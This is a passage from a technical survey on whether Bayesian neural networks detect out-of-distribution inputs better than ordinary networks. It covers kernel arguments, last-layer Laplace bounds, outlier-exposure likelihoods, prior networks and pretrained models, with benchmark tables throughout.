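| Monte Carlo dropout, Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.0 to 1.8 over MSP | One training run, repeated passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout, Mitros and colleagues | Four small-image datasets | 2.4 on average, same score (entropy) | One training run, repeated passes |
| SWAG, Mitros and colleagues | Four small-image datasets | 5.6 on average, same score (entropy) | One training run, repeated passes |
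| Monte Carlo dropout, Galil and colleagues | ImageNet | Slight, same score (entropy) | 30 passes |
| Variational inference, Raina and Schmah | 500 to 5,000 MNIST digits | 16 to 39, same score (entropy); 2 to 7 between the best scores | 500 passes |
| Variational inference, Raina and Schmah | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, pretrained network | 0.7, same score (entropy) | 500 passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout, Wu and colleagues | Requests to a dialogue system | 18 to 20, same score (MSP) | 100 passes |
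| Monte Carlo dropout, Wu and colleagues | Requests to a dialogue system | About 4, same score (entropy) | 100 passes |

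## Why can Bayesian uncertainty stay low on unfamiliar inputs?

The networks in a Bayesian posterior disagree about an input only if the prior allows functions that fit the training data about equally well but differ at that input. The prior may not allow such functions for an unfamiliar input, so uncertainty can stay low there. D'Angelo and Henning show that this happens even with exact Bayesian inference, so a better approximation of the posterior would not solve the problem.

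The simplest example has only two hypotheses, functions g and h that differ at every input. The training data come from g and cover a limited range. Once the data rule out h, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even outside that range.

Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to each of two functions, g(x) and h(x) = g(x) + 1, and each training target is g(x) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 20 training examples, the odds in favour of g are typically about e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1. The variance of the function's value falls from 0.25 to about 0.00005 at every input, however far that input is from the training data. This certainty is correct given the prior, which excluded every other function.

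Neural networks can represent many functions. Whether those functions disagree on unfamiliar inputs depends on the prior over functions, which follows from the architecture and the prior over weights.

### How the architecture determines the kernel

Exact inference is out of reach for ordinary networks but possible for infinitely wide ones, at least in regression. Before training, each unit adds up contributions from the layer below, with random weights. As the layers grow wider, the central limit theorem makes these sums Gaussian, and the network becomes a Gaussian process. Its kernel depends only on the architecture and the prior variances of the weights and biases, σ_w² and σ_b². For one hidden layer of ReLU units and inputs with d values, the kernel is

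k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) · √(k₀(x, x) · k₀(x′, x′)) · [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

k₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/d

cos θ = k₀(x, x′) / √(k₀(x, x) · k₀(x′, x′))

The ReLU kernel's covariance depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, with length scale l, depends only on the distance between them. Its prior variance is the same everywhere, while the ReLU kernel's grows with the square of the input's length.

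Training data then reduce the variance. With the RBF kernel, they reduce it most where training inputs are dense, so the remaining uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. D'Angelo and Henning found no such interpretation for the ReLU kernel.

A comparison of the RBF kernel with an infinitely wide ReLU network used 20 training inputs drawn from two Gaussian clusters, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. The ReLU network also learned the task well, but its uncertainty did not follow the clusters.

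A smaller calculation shows the difference. Put one training input at each cluster centre, with a noise variance of 0.02, and set l, σ_w² and σ_b² to 1. The kernels then give these variances before and after training:

| Test input | RBF before | RBF after | ReLU before | ReLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), a training input | 1.00 | 0.02 | 3.50 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0), midway between the two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
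| (2, −2), off to one side | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 1.70 |

The midpoint is almost three units from either training input, yet the ReLU kernel's variance falls by three quarters there. ReLU networks tend to continue in nearly straight lines, so data on both sides largely determine the function in between. In a second experiment, with training inputs on two concentric rings, only the RBF kernel and a network built from RBF units gave high uncertainty in the centre and in the gap between the rings.

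D'Angelo and Henning also sampled the posteriors of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty looked much like that of the corresponding Gaussian process. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe had argued earlier, in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), that the small gains in benchmarks point to limits like these and not only to poor approximations.

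The two-dimensional comparisons rely on plots, and the RBF kernel's advantage did not carry over to images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images to distinguish two MNIST digits, and repeated this for five pairs. The outliers were the other eight digits or pictures of clothing.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, l = 1 | 99.4% | 84.9% | 89.3% |
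| RBF, l = 5 | 99.5% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| RBF, l = 10 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.0% |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The RBF kernel compares images by their distance in pixel space. Some outliers were closer to the training digits than some test digits were, so no length scale could accept all the test digits and reject all the outliers. The ReLU kernel gave good results, but when D'Angelo and Henning searched two-dimensional slices of image space for its points of lowest uncertainty, the images they found barely resembled digits. Its good results therefore don't show that it had learned what digits look like. The kernel argument shows that nothing guarantees high uncertainty on outliers, but it doesn't imply that ReLU networks will detect them badly.

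Uncertainty that perfectly matched the density of the training data would still not be an ideal detector, because the ideal score also depends on where the outliers are. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a one-dimensional example in which in-distribution (ID) inputs and outliers follow Gaussians with a variance of 1, centred at 0 and 2 respectively. Ranking inputs by their exact ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while the ideal score, the ratio of the ID density to the outlier density, gives 92.1%. The density score wrongly flags ID inputs around −2, where outliers almost never occur.

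### When generalising well removes the uncertainty

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation can conflict with high uncertainty on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Their example is a noisy sine wave with 35 training points spread over about two periods. They fitted it with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions:

k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(π|x − x′|/P) / l²)

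With the periodic kernel, two inputs exactly one period P apart have a covariance of 1, so knowing the function at one determines it at the other. This kernel reduced the mean squared error on test data from 0.029 to 0.014. Outside the training range, uncertainty rose again with the RBF kernel but stayed low with the periodic one. A detector based on the periodic kernel's uncertainty would therefore miss these inputs, even though that kernel gave the lower test error.

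The general argument uses PAC-Bayes theory, which gives upper bounds on a model's expected error. These bounds are tighter when the posterior fits the data and stays close to the prior, so they favour a prior limited to a few suitable functions. But such a prior also leaves fewer functions that could disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

However, the periodic model's confidence outside the training range is justified, because its predictions there are good. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a similar case, a function that repeats as the squared distance from the origin increases. For 56.3% of the distant test points, the training data and the function's periodicity together determined the exact answer. A nearest-neighbour detector rejected all the distant points, including these. An ensemble of six networks was instead overconfident. Its average error was above 4, although the true function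 always lies between −1 and 1, and its members disagreed by only about a quarter of that error.

The conflict is weaker for unseen classes. An apple has no correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes, so being certain about it can't improve accuracy. The conflict matters more under covariate shift. A prior that keeps predictions stable in fog would reduce uncertainty about foggy photographs, but a user who wants those photographs labelled would welcome that.

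### What a Gaussian over the last layer guarantees

Bayesian methods do have a proven advantage far from the training data, where an ordinary ReLU network can become arbitrarily confident. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that, for two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to limit this confidence.

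Let φ be the input's features, and let the last layer's weights have mean μ and covariance Σ. The logit then has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ. Averaging the prediction over the weights gives a confidence of approximately

sigmoid(|z|), with z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

The proof compares how the top and bottom of this fraction grow:

1. Multiply an input by a growing factor δ. Far enough out, the features grow in proportion to δ.
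2. The mean logit in the numerator then grows in proportion to δ, but so does the logit's standard deviation in the denominator, and the ratio levels off.
3. The numerator is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖, and φᵀΣφ is at least λ‖φ‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The limiting confidence is therefore at most sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)).

With a single feature, μ = 1 and Σ = 1, an ordinary network has a confidence of 73%, 99.995% and almost exactly 100% at feature values of 1, 10 and 100. The Bayesian version has a confidence of 70%, 82.9% and 83.1%. Under this approximation, both versions predict the same class because z has the same sign as the original logit.

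The proof covers only two classes, so Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks with more. They applied a last-layer Laplace approximation to trained networks and used the highest class probability as the score. The extreme outliers were noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 2,000. The table gives AUROC.

| Training data | Outliers | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
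| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN rooms and scenes | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Extreme noise | 10.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN rooms and scenes | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Extreme noise | 2.8% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | Clothing | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| MNIST | Extreme noise | 0.1% | 9.6% |

The method almost completely solved the problem for extreme noise on the CIFAR datasets, but it improved detection of real photographs by less than two points. On MNIST it failed even for extreme noise, where its average confidence was 99.9%. A Laplace approximation over all layers, which requires more computation, raised AUROC there to 97.3%.

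Tuning may have contributed to these results. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance to give high confidence on held-out ID images and low confidence on noise images. This noise was the same basic type as the extreme outliers, though it was not scaled up.

The limit on confidence can also be too high to be useful. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces this to the logit's variance, which grows only with the square of the distance from the data. Its method adds infinitely many ReLU features, which make the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean logit, so with two classes the confidence eventually falls to 50%.

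Neither result guarantees anything for near-OOD inputs. In the last-layer method, the image affects confidence only through its features φ. If a network trained without buses gives a bus the same features as a truck, the bus also gets the same logit mean and variance, and therefore the same confidence. The guarantee also concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but an ordinary photograph has bounded pixel values.

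### Which class, or any class at all?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues more broadly that a classifier's probabilities describe which known class an input belongs to, assuming it belongs to one. Splitting this uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts keeps that assumption, so neither part is the probability that the input belongs to no known class.

A classifier can be uncertain about familiar images too. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the dataset's classes, so more than one label is correct. The researchers used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked collection of images from new classes. Logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%, because the classifiers were also uncertain about the familiar photographs.

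In theory, a Bayesian network can avoid this mistake by using mutual information, which ignores ambiguity that all its sampled networks agree on. But Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two kinds of uncertainty were strongly correlated on ImageNet, which makes this approach less convincing in practice.

Bayesian methods have more trouble avoiding the reverse error, high confidence on an unfamiliar image. On the "striped" category of Textures, logit-based scores from ImageNet classifiers did about as well as chance. Some of these images may contain known objects, such as the zebra that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, so high confidence is not always a mistake. A smaller experiment avoids this problem. A network trained to distinguish cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on those dogs completely overlapped with its confidence on real trucks. If every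 network in the posterior relies on features that dogs and trucks share, averaging their predictions won't reveal the error.

Features can fail for the same reason. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

To estimate how much information the features contain, the researchers trained a linear classifier, an "oracle", on labelled examples of both ID and OOD features. It still made mistakes on new examples, and even with features from a very large DINOv2 model, its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. A linear oracle can't prove the researchers' claim that this shortfall is irreducible for any feature-based method. For example, if outliers lie in the middle of a ring of familiar clusters, no straight boundary can separate them, but a distance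 score could.

The oracle also shows how much worse detection is when the relevant features are unknown. The researchers used examples of the outliers to choose the most useful directions in feature space, which raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average. Directions chosen for one outlier set often made detection worse on another, so a developer can't choose them in advance without knowing what the outliers will look like.

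*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap. With one newsgroup as the unseen class, a linear classifier trained on labelled outliers reached an AUROC of 88%, while detectors without outlier examples scored between 51% and 60%. Balachandran also warns against treating every failure as fundamental. On a benchmark of scanned documents, one detector scored 32.6%, well below chance, because the training data included the supposedly unseen class. Removing that class and retraining raised the score to 91.1%.

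### More familiar data, less disagreement

Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, but inputs can still be out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues from this that epistemic uncertainty doesn't measure whether an input is OOD.

The researchers tested this with features from an ImageNet classifier. They trained a linear layer on these features to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to the posterior over its weights. As they added ID training images, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary classifier with a single set of weights.

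The last-layer guarantee can weaken in the same way. In the example with one feature, a weight variance of 1 limited confidence to about 83%. If 100 times more data reduces the variance to 0.01, the limit rises above 99.9999%.

This doesn't happen in every Bayesian model. A linear layer on fixed features has relatively few weights, and ID data can determine all of them. With an RBF kernel, more data inside the two clusters would reduce uncertainty there but leave it high in the gap, so detection could improve. D'Angelo and Henning note that disagreement outside the range of the data may persist even with infinite data. The linear-layer experiment doesn't show which case a full Bayesian network resembles.

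The researchers warn especially about systems with plenty of in-distribution data, so the case for Bayesian methods is stronger when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah's Bayesian gain on MNIST shrank as the training set grew, but this is weak evidence because their baseline was erratic.

### Choosing a better prior

A better prior over functions could address the kernel problem. Infinitely wide networks with cosine activations have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and networks built from RBF units can behave similarly. But an RBF kernel applied to raw images compares them by pixel distance, which the MNIST results show is a poor measure of similarity. Spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes apply the RBF kernel to learned features, but they can still miss an outlier if its features resemble those of the training data.

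The prior over weights also affects uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same network with two different weight priors. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different.

Some methods set the weight prior so that the network behaves like a particular Gaussian process. The ridgelet prior, for example, does this within a region of input space that the developer specifies beforehand, but the network may not behave like that process outside the region. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to training on OOD data, because both require the developer to anticipate where unfamiliar inputs will lie.

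### Is OOD detection a fair test of epistemic uncertainty?

Researchers often use OOD benchmarks to show that a new method approximates the posterior well. D'Angelo and Henning object that this makes sense only if the true posterior is known to be a good OOD detector. Otherwise, a method could improve its OOD score by approximating the posterior less accurately.

Paplhám and colleagues argue that common measures of epistemic uncertainty, including mutual information, estimate regret, which is how much worse a prediction is, on average, than the best possible prediction for the same input. Suppose people are evenly split on whether a blurry picture shows a cat or a dog. A prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has no regret, although it is very uncertain, while a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) has a regret of 0.51 under log loss. An apple shown to a cat–dog classifier has no true distribution over those two labels,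 so this kind of regret isn't defined for it.

To measure regret, they used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and ranked 14 uncertainty methods. The regret ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by near-OOD detection and 0.04 with the ranking by far-OOD detection. Random variation can't easily explain this, since two separate sets of training runs gave regret rankings with a correlation of 0.93. The disagreement was smaller in other tests. Two other loss functions gave correlations between 0.22 and 0.53 on CIFAR-10H, and a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age gave 0.64 for near-OOD and 0.47 for far-OOD.

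A method can therefore estimate epistemic uncertainty well and still be a poor OOD detector. This is a good defence of Bayesian methods used to estimate regret, but it doesn't help someone who needs to detect unseen classes.

Guerin and colleagues (2022) question the value of OOD detection as a goal in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a classifier's monitor should be judged by how well it discards wrong predictions. In their experiments, good OOD results could give a false impression of safety and did not show which monitor caught errors best.

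In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) as vague. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and warn that progress on OOD data may hold only in limited cases. Kristiadi and colleagues' results illustrate this risk, because a method that detected extreme noise almost perfectly barely improved detection of real photographs.

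D'Angelo and Henning propose another test that doesn't require choosing a set of outliers. It generates inputs on which the model has low uncertainty and checks whether they resemble the training data. The RBF kernel gave sensible results in two dimensions, but on MNIST neither the RBF nor the ReLU kernel produced uncertainty suitable for generating realistic digits.

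## Can Bayesian networks be trained with outliers too?

Bayesian networks can learn from outliers too, which removes most of their disadvantage against outlier exposure (OE). The difficulty is deciding how an outlier should change the posterior. Training on a photograph labelled "cat" multiplies each network's posterior weight by the probability that network gave to "cat". A photograph of an apple has no correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes, so it isn't obvious what to multiply by.

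Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, suspected that Bayesian networks detect outliers worse than OE networks because they train on less data, and not because of a flaw in Bayesian inference. Earlier Bayesian work had used outliers at most to tune settings such as the prior variance. They tried four ways of giving an outlier a likelihood:

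- **None class:** The network gets one extra output, which is the correct label for every outlier. The ordinary likelihood then applies unchanged.
- **Soft labels:** Every label becomes a list of probabilities, such as (1, 0, 0) for an image of the first of three classes and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for an outlier. The likelihood is the density of that list under a Dirichlet distribution centred on the network's prediction.
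- **Mixed labels:** In-distribution (ID) images keep their ordinary labels and likelihood, and only outliers use the Dirichlet distribution.
- **OE likelihood:** Each outlier enters the dataset K times, once with each of the K class labels.

The OE likelihood reproduces the standard OE loss, H(U, p). An outlier contributes the product p_1 · … · p_K, whose logarithm is −K · H(U, p). With three classes, the product is 0.002 for a prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and 0.037 for a uniform one, so the posterior gives more weight to networks whose predictions on outliers are close to uniform.

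Kristiadi and colleagues consider the none class the cleanest of these methods in Bayesian terms and the OE likelihood the most ad hoc. Soft labels have a practical problem because the Dirichlet density involves the logarithm of every entry in the label, which is undefined when an entry is zero.

### The same outliers, with and without Bayesian inference

Their main Bayesian method was a Laplace approximation over all layers, ignoring correlations between weights. The training outliers were shrunken ImageNet photographs. The table gives averages over six outlier sets for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100. Lower FPR95 is better.

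| Model | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, no outliers | 52.4% | 93.2% | 81.0% | 79.6% |
| Laplace, no outliers | 53.6% | 93.1% | 81.3% | 80.8% |
| Deep ensemble, no outliers | 32.3% | 95.3% | 73.3% | 84.4% |
| Single network, OE | 22.8% | 96.3% | 54.0% | 85.0% |
| Laplace, OE likelihood | 23.3% | 96.3% | 53.9% | 85.5% |
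| Laplace, soft labels | 38.5% | 93.4% | 60.9% | 84.5% |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 21.8% | 96.6% | 52.5% | 87.3% |
| Laplace, none class | 20.1% | 96.7% | 47.4% | 89.1% |

The single OE network and its Laplace version use the same loss, so comparing them isolates the effect of Bayesian inference, which is close to zero. Adding outliers lowered FPR95 by about 30 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on CIFAR-100, whether or not the network was Bayesian. The pattern was the same for text classifiers on film reviews, where OE lowered FPR95 from 100% to 0% both with and without the Laplace approximation.

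So the gap comes mostly from the data, as Kristiadi and colleagues suspected. But this Laplace approximation is crude, and it made almost no difference without outliers either, so the experiment is a weak test of what better inference could add.

The none class did best, but the main results don't include an ordinary network with one. Some of the lead may come from the extra class rather than Bayesian inference, since a similar non-Bayesian method slightly beat standard OE in most of the OpenOOD tests described earlier.

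Two near-OOD tests are exceptions to the averages. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the ensemble trained without outliers reached an AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.1% for OE. With the datasets swapped, the ensemble reached 79.8% and OE 77.1%. The ensemble also beat every outlier-trained Laplace and variational network on both tests.

### Outliers as images that annotators disagree about

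*Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (Wang and Aitchison, 2021) derives a likelihood from the way people build image datasets. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told to leave out doubtful images, and ImageNet's creators required several annotators to agree on a label.

Suppose S annotators label an image independently, and each chooses class k with probability p_k. The image enters the dataset only if they all agree.

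1. The probability that all S annotators choose class k is p_k^S.
2. The probability that they agree on any class is the sum of these terms, p_1^S + … + p_K^S.
3. The probability that they don't all agree, which is the likelihood of an outlier, is therefore

P(no agreement) = 1 − (p_1^S + … + p_K^S)

With ten classes and two annotators, a uniform prediction gives 1 − 10 · 0.1² = 0.90. A prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives 1 − (0.91² + 9 · 0.01²) = 0.17. The expression is largest for a uniform prediction and zero for a certain one, so maximising it on outliers has much the same effect as OE.

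Wang and Aitchison used S = 10, which raises the second figure to 0.61. Adding annotators always makes disagreement more likely, so they added a learned constant that adjusts the overall rate. With S = 10, the outlier's prediction also doesn't need to be uniform, because an even split between two classes already gives a 0.998 probability of disagreement.

In this account, uncertainty about an outlier is aleatoric. An annotator who has to label a radio as either a cat or a dog can only guess, however much she knows about cats and dogs. This helps explain why softmax confidence can detect outliers, although Bayesian arguments for outlier detection are usually based on epistemic uncertainty. However, the account covers only inputs without a clear label. If all the annotators would label a bus as a truck, the model treats the bus as in-distribution.

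The experiments compared a Bayesian network without outliers, standard OE, and a Bayesian network with the new likelihood. Both Bayesian networks averaged samples from a Markov chain method, and all three used predictive entropy as the score. The table gives AUROC for the two sets of real images.

| Training data | Outliers | Bayesian, no outliers | OE | Bayesian with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
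| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 89.4% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.4% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 76.0% | 75.2% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% |

The combined method also scored 100% on three kinds of artificial noise and shapes. Wang and Aitchison conclude that combining both kinds of uncertainty with outliers works better than either kind alone.

That conclusion also requires testing the new likelihood on a single ordinary network, which they didn't do. Without that test, the gain of 4 to 12 points over OE could come from the likelihood, the averaging or both. The OE baseline was also weak. On three of the four real-image tests, it did worse than a Bayesian network trained without outliers, whereas in the 2022 study OE clearly beat the Bayesian methods on average.

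### Training the spread of a distribution directly

Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, introduced, imitate an ensemble with one network. Like DUL, the training method described earlier, a prior network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over possible predictions. Its parameters come from the logits:

α_k = exp(z_k), α_0 = α_1 + … + α_K

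The average prediction is α_k/α_0, which is the ordinary softmax, and a larger α_0 means a narrower distribution. Ordinary training leaves α_0 undetermined, because multiplying every α_k by the same number doesn't change the softmax.

A prior network is trained to output a narrow distribution around the correct class for ID images. For outliers, the target is a flat distribution, with α_k = 1 for every class, in which all predictions are equally likely. The logarithm of α_0 is the energy score at a temperature of 1, so this training controls the overall level of the logits, much as the later energy loss does.

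A prior network trained with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as the outliers reached an AUROC of 94.3% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 88.7% for an ordinary network and 89.2% for Monte Carlo dropout. All three used entropy as the score, and the prior network's AUROC was the same with mutual information. Neither baseline was trained on outliers, so the result doesn't show that the Dirichlet distribution helped.

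The Dirichlet distribution was more useful when familiar images were ambiguous. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to the MNIST digits and to characters from other alphabets, in both training and testing. The ordinary network's AUROC with entropy fell from 98.8% to 58.4%. The prior network's AUROC with differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is, fell only from 100.0% to 99.8%.

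Training with the original loss could also make the network treat ambiguous images as outliers. Suppose half of a group of similar images are labeled "cat" and half "dog", with target parameters of (101, 1) and (1, 101). The network has to cover both peaks with one distribution, so that distribution is broad, as it would be for outliers. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) reversed the direction of the divergence in the loss. The ideal output is then the average of the two sets of parameters, (51, 51), which gives a narrow peak at even odds. The change cut the classification error on CIFAR-10 from 14.7% to 7.5%.

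They compared the new version with an ensemble of five networks trained without outliers, using mutual information for both. The CIFAR-10 prior network used CIFAR-100 images as training outliers, and the CIFAR-100 prior network used Tiny ImageNet images.

| ID data | Test outliers | Ensemble, no outliers | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 93.2% | 95.7% |
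| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 85.6% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 57.8% |

The ensemble trained without outliers was again better at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, this time by almost 19 points. Malinin and Gales blame the classifier and the choice of training outliers. As with OE, the network may have learned to recognise the source of the training outliers, which would help with LSUN but not with CIFAR-10.

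Some relatives of prior networks need no outliers in training. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) lists several, and Gillis and Trappenberg include posterior networks from 2020, which take account of the density of the data instead.

### Using a posterior to choose outliers

A posterior can also help to select the training outliers, with an ordinary network doing the detection. Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, add a Bayesian linear layer that predicts from an image's features φ(x) whether it is an outlier. Its targets are 3 for outliers and −3 for ID images, so a prediction near zero means that the image lies near the boundary. Each epoch works as follows:

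1. Draw one weight vector w from the layer's posterior.
2. Score 400,000 candidate outliers by −|w · φ(x)| and keep the 50,000 with the highest scores, which are those nearest the boundary.
3. Train the main network on them for one epoch with the energy loss.
4. Update the posterior using features from the last four epochs.

Drawing w at random, called Thompson sampling, varies the choice of outliers most where the boundary is still uncertain. At test time, the score is just the energy of a single network.

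A network trained with the same energy loss as POEM, but on random outliers, missed 4.6% of test outliers on CIFAR-10 and 19.3% on CIFAR-100. POEM lowered these figures to 2.5% and 15.1%, but training took 10.3 hours instead of 5.0. Using three times as many random outliers took 8.9 hours and barely helped. A method that picks hard outliers without a posterior also missed more than POEM (4.4% and 20.0%), but it trains with a different loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the posterior.

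### Asking for disagreement through the prior

In a Bayesian network, the OE likelihood pushes every sampled network towards the same uniform prediction on outliers, so the better the training works, the more the networks agree. Mutual information then falls towards zero on the inputs where it should be high, and the detector has to rely on entropy or top probability instead.

A prior over functions could in principle do the opposite and make the networks vary widely at chosen outlier inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues advise against simply moving the OE term into the prior, because a prior that depends on data is controversial and complicates variational inference.

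Recent research on such priors has tackled more basic problems. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, train the activation functions and find that a network with one wide hidden layer can then match a desired prior over functions. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), on reinforcement learning, places the prior on the distribution of the data instead of on the weights, to preserve uncertainty wherever no data have appeared, including gaps between clusters. The developer still has to specify which data are possible.

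### What Bayesian inference still adds

Averaging several networks still seems to improve detection when the single network and the ensemble train on the same outliers, but by less than without outliers. In the experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, adding a none class to the deep ensemble lowered its FPR95 from 32.3% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.3% to 44.4% on CIFAR-100. These rates are about three points better than those of the Laplace version with a none class. If the Laplace approximation again added almost nothing to a single network, the ensemble contributed roughly three points. Without outliers, it contributed 20 points on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100, although most of the 20 came from a single test set of uniform noise.

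Calibration improved more clearly. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 13.2 percentage points for the OE network and 8.8 for the Laplace version trained with the same loss. On CIFAR-100, the gap fell from 15.0 to 4.4. Some of this improvement may come from tuning, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the Laplace prior to give accurate probabilities on held-out images. The ensemble without outliers was better calibrated than either, with gaps of 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100.

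The Bayesian version also limits confidence far from both the training data and the training outliers. In a two-dimensional example with outliers drawn from a square around the data, the OE network was suitably uncertain inside the square but overconfident far outside it, where the Laplace versions were less confident.

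## Does the comparison change for large pretrained models?

Pretraining on a large and varied dataset usually improves OOD detection, often by more than changing the detection score does. It is much less clear whether Bayesian methods add anything to such models, because most recent studies of them measure calibration rather than detection.

Pretraining also changes what "in-distribution" means. CIFAR-10 has no bus class, so a network trained only on CIFAR-10 may not learn what separates buses from trucks. A model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images has almost certainly been trained on images of both, but buses are still OOD for the CIFAR-10 task. For such a model, "in-distribution" means "belonging to one of the task's classes", whatever else was in the pretraining data.

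### Larger models and more data

In 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reported in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that large-scale pretraining improves detection, and later work with bigger models supported this finding.

For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared two pretrained models with an ordinary supervised classifier on ImageNet-1K. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions and can classify images from the class names alone, without further training (zero-shot classification). DINOv2 learned from images without labels, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on its features. All three used the same transformer architecture, ViT-Base.

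DINOv2 beat the supervised network on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, and it also classified ImageNet more accurately. CLIP did much better than the supervised network on far-OOD inputs but had no clear advantage on near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues think it is too early to judge CLIP, because most existing scores don't work with a zero-shot classifier. They tested only MSP and the maximum logit.

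*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* covers a wider range of model sizes. The table gives the share of outliers the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ImageNet images. ImageNet-OOD is the hand-checked set of new classes, and the last row shows results for the largest DINOv2 model.

| Model | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
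|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| DINOv2, ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Detection improves steadily down the table, but the best model still misses almost half of the harder outliers. The features are part of the problem. Even the linear oracle described earlier, which trains on labelled outliers, fell more than five AUROC points short of perfect with this model. Across 12 models, this shortfall shrank extremely slowly with scale.

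Larger models also didn't solve the rest of the problem, which is finding the useful features without examples of the outliers. At every model size, the best of six standard scores did worse than the oracle.

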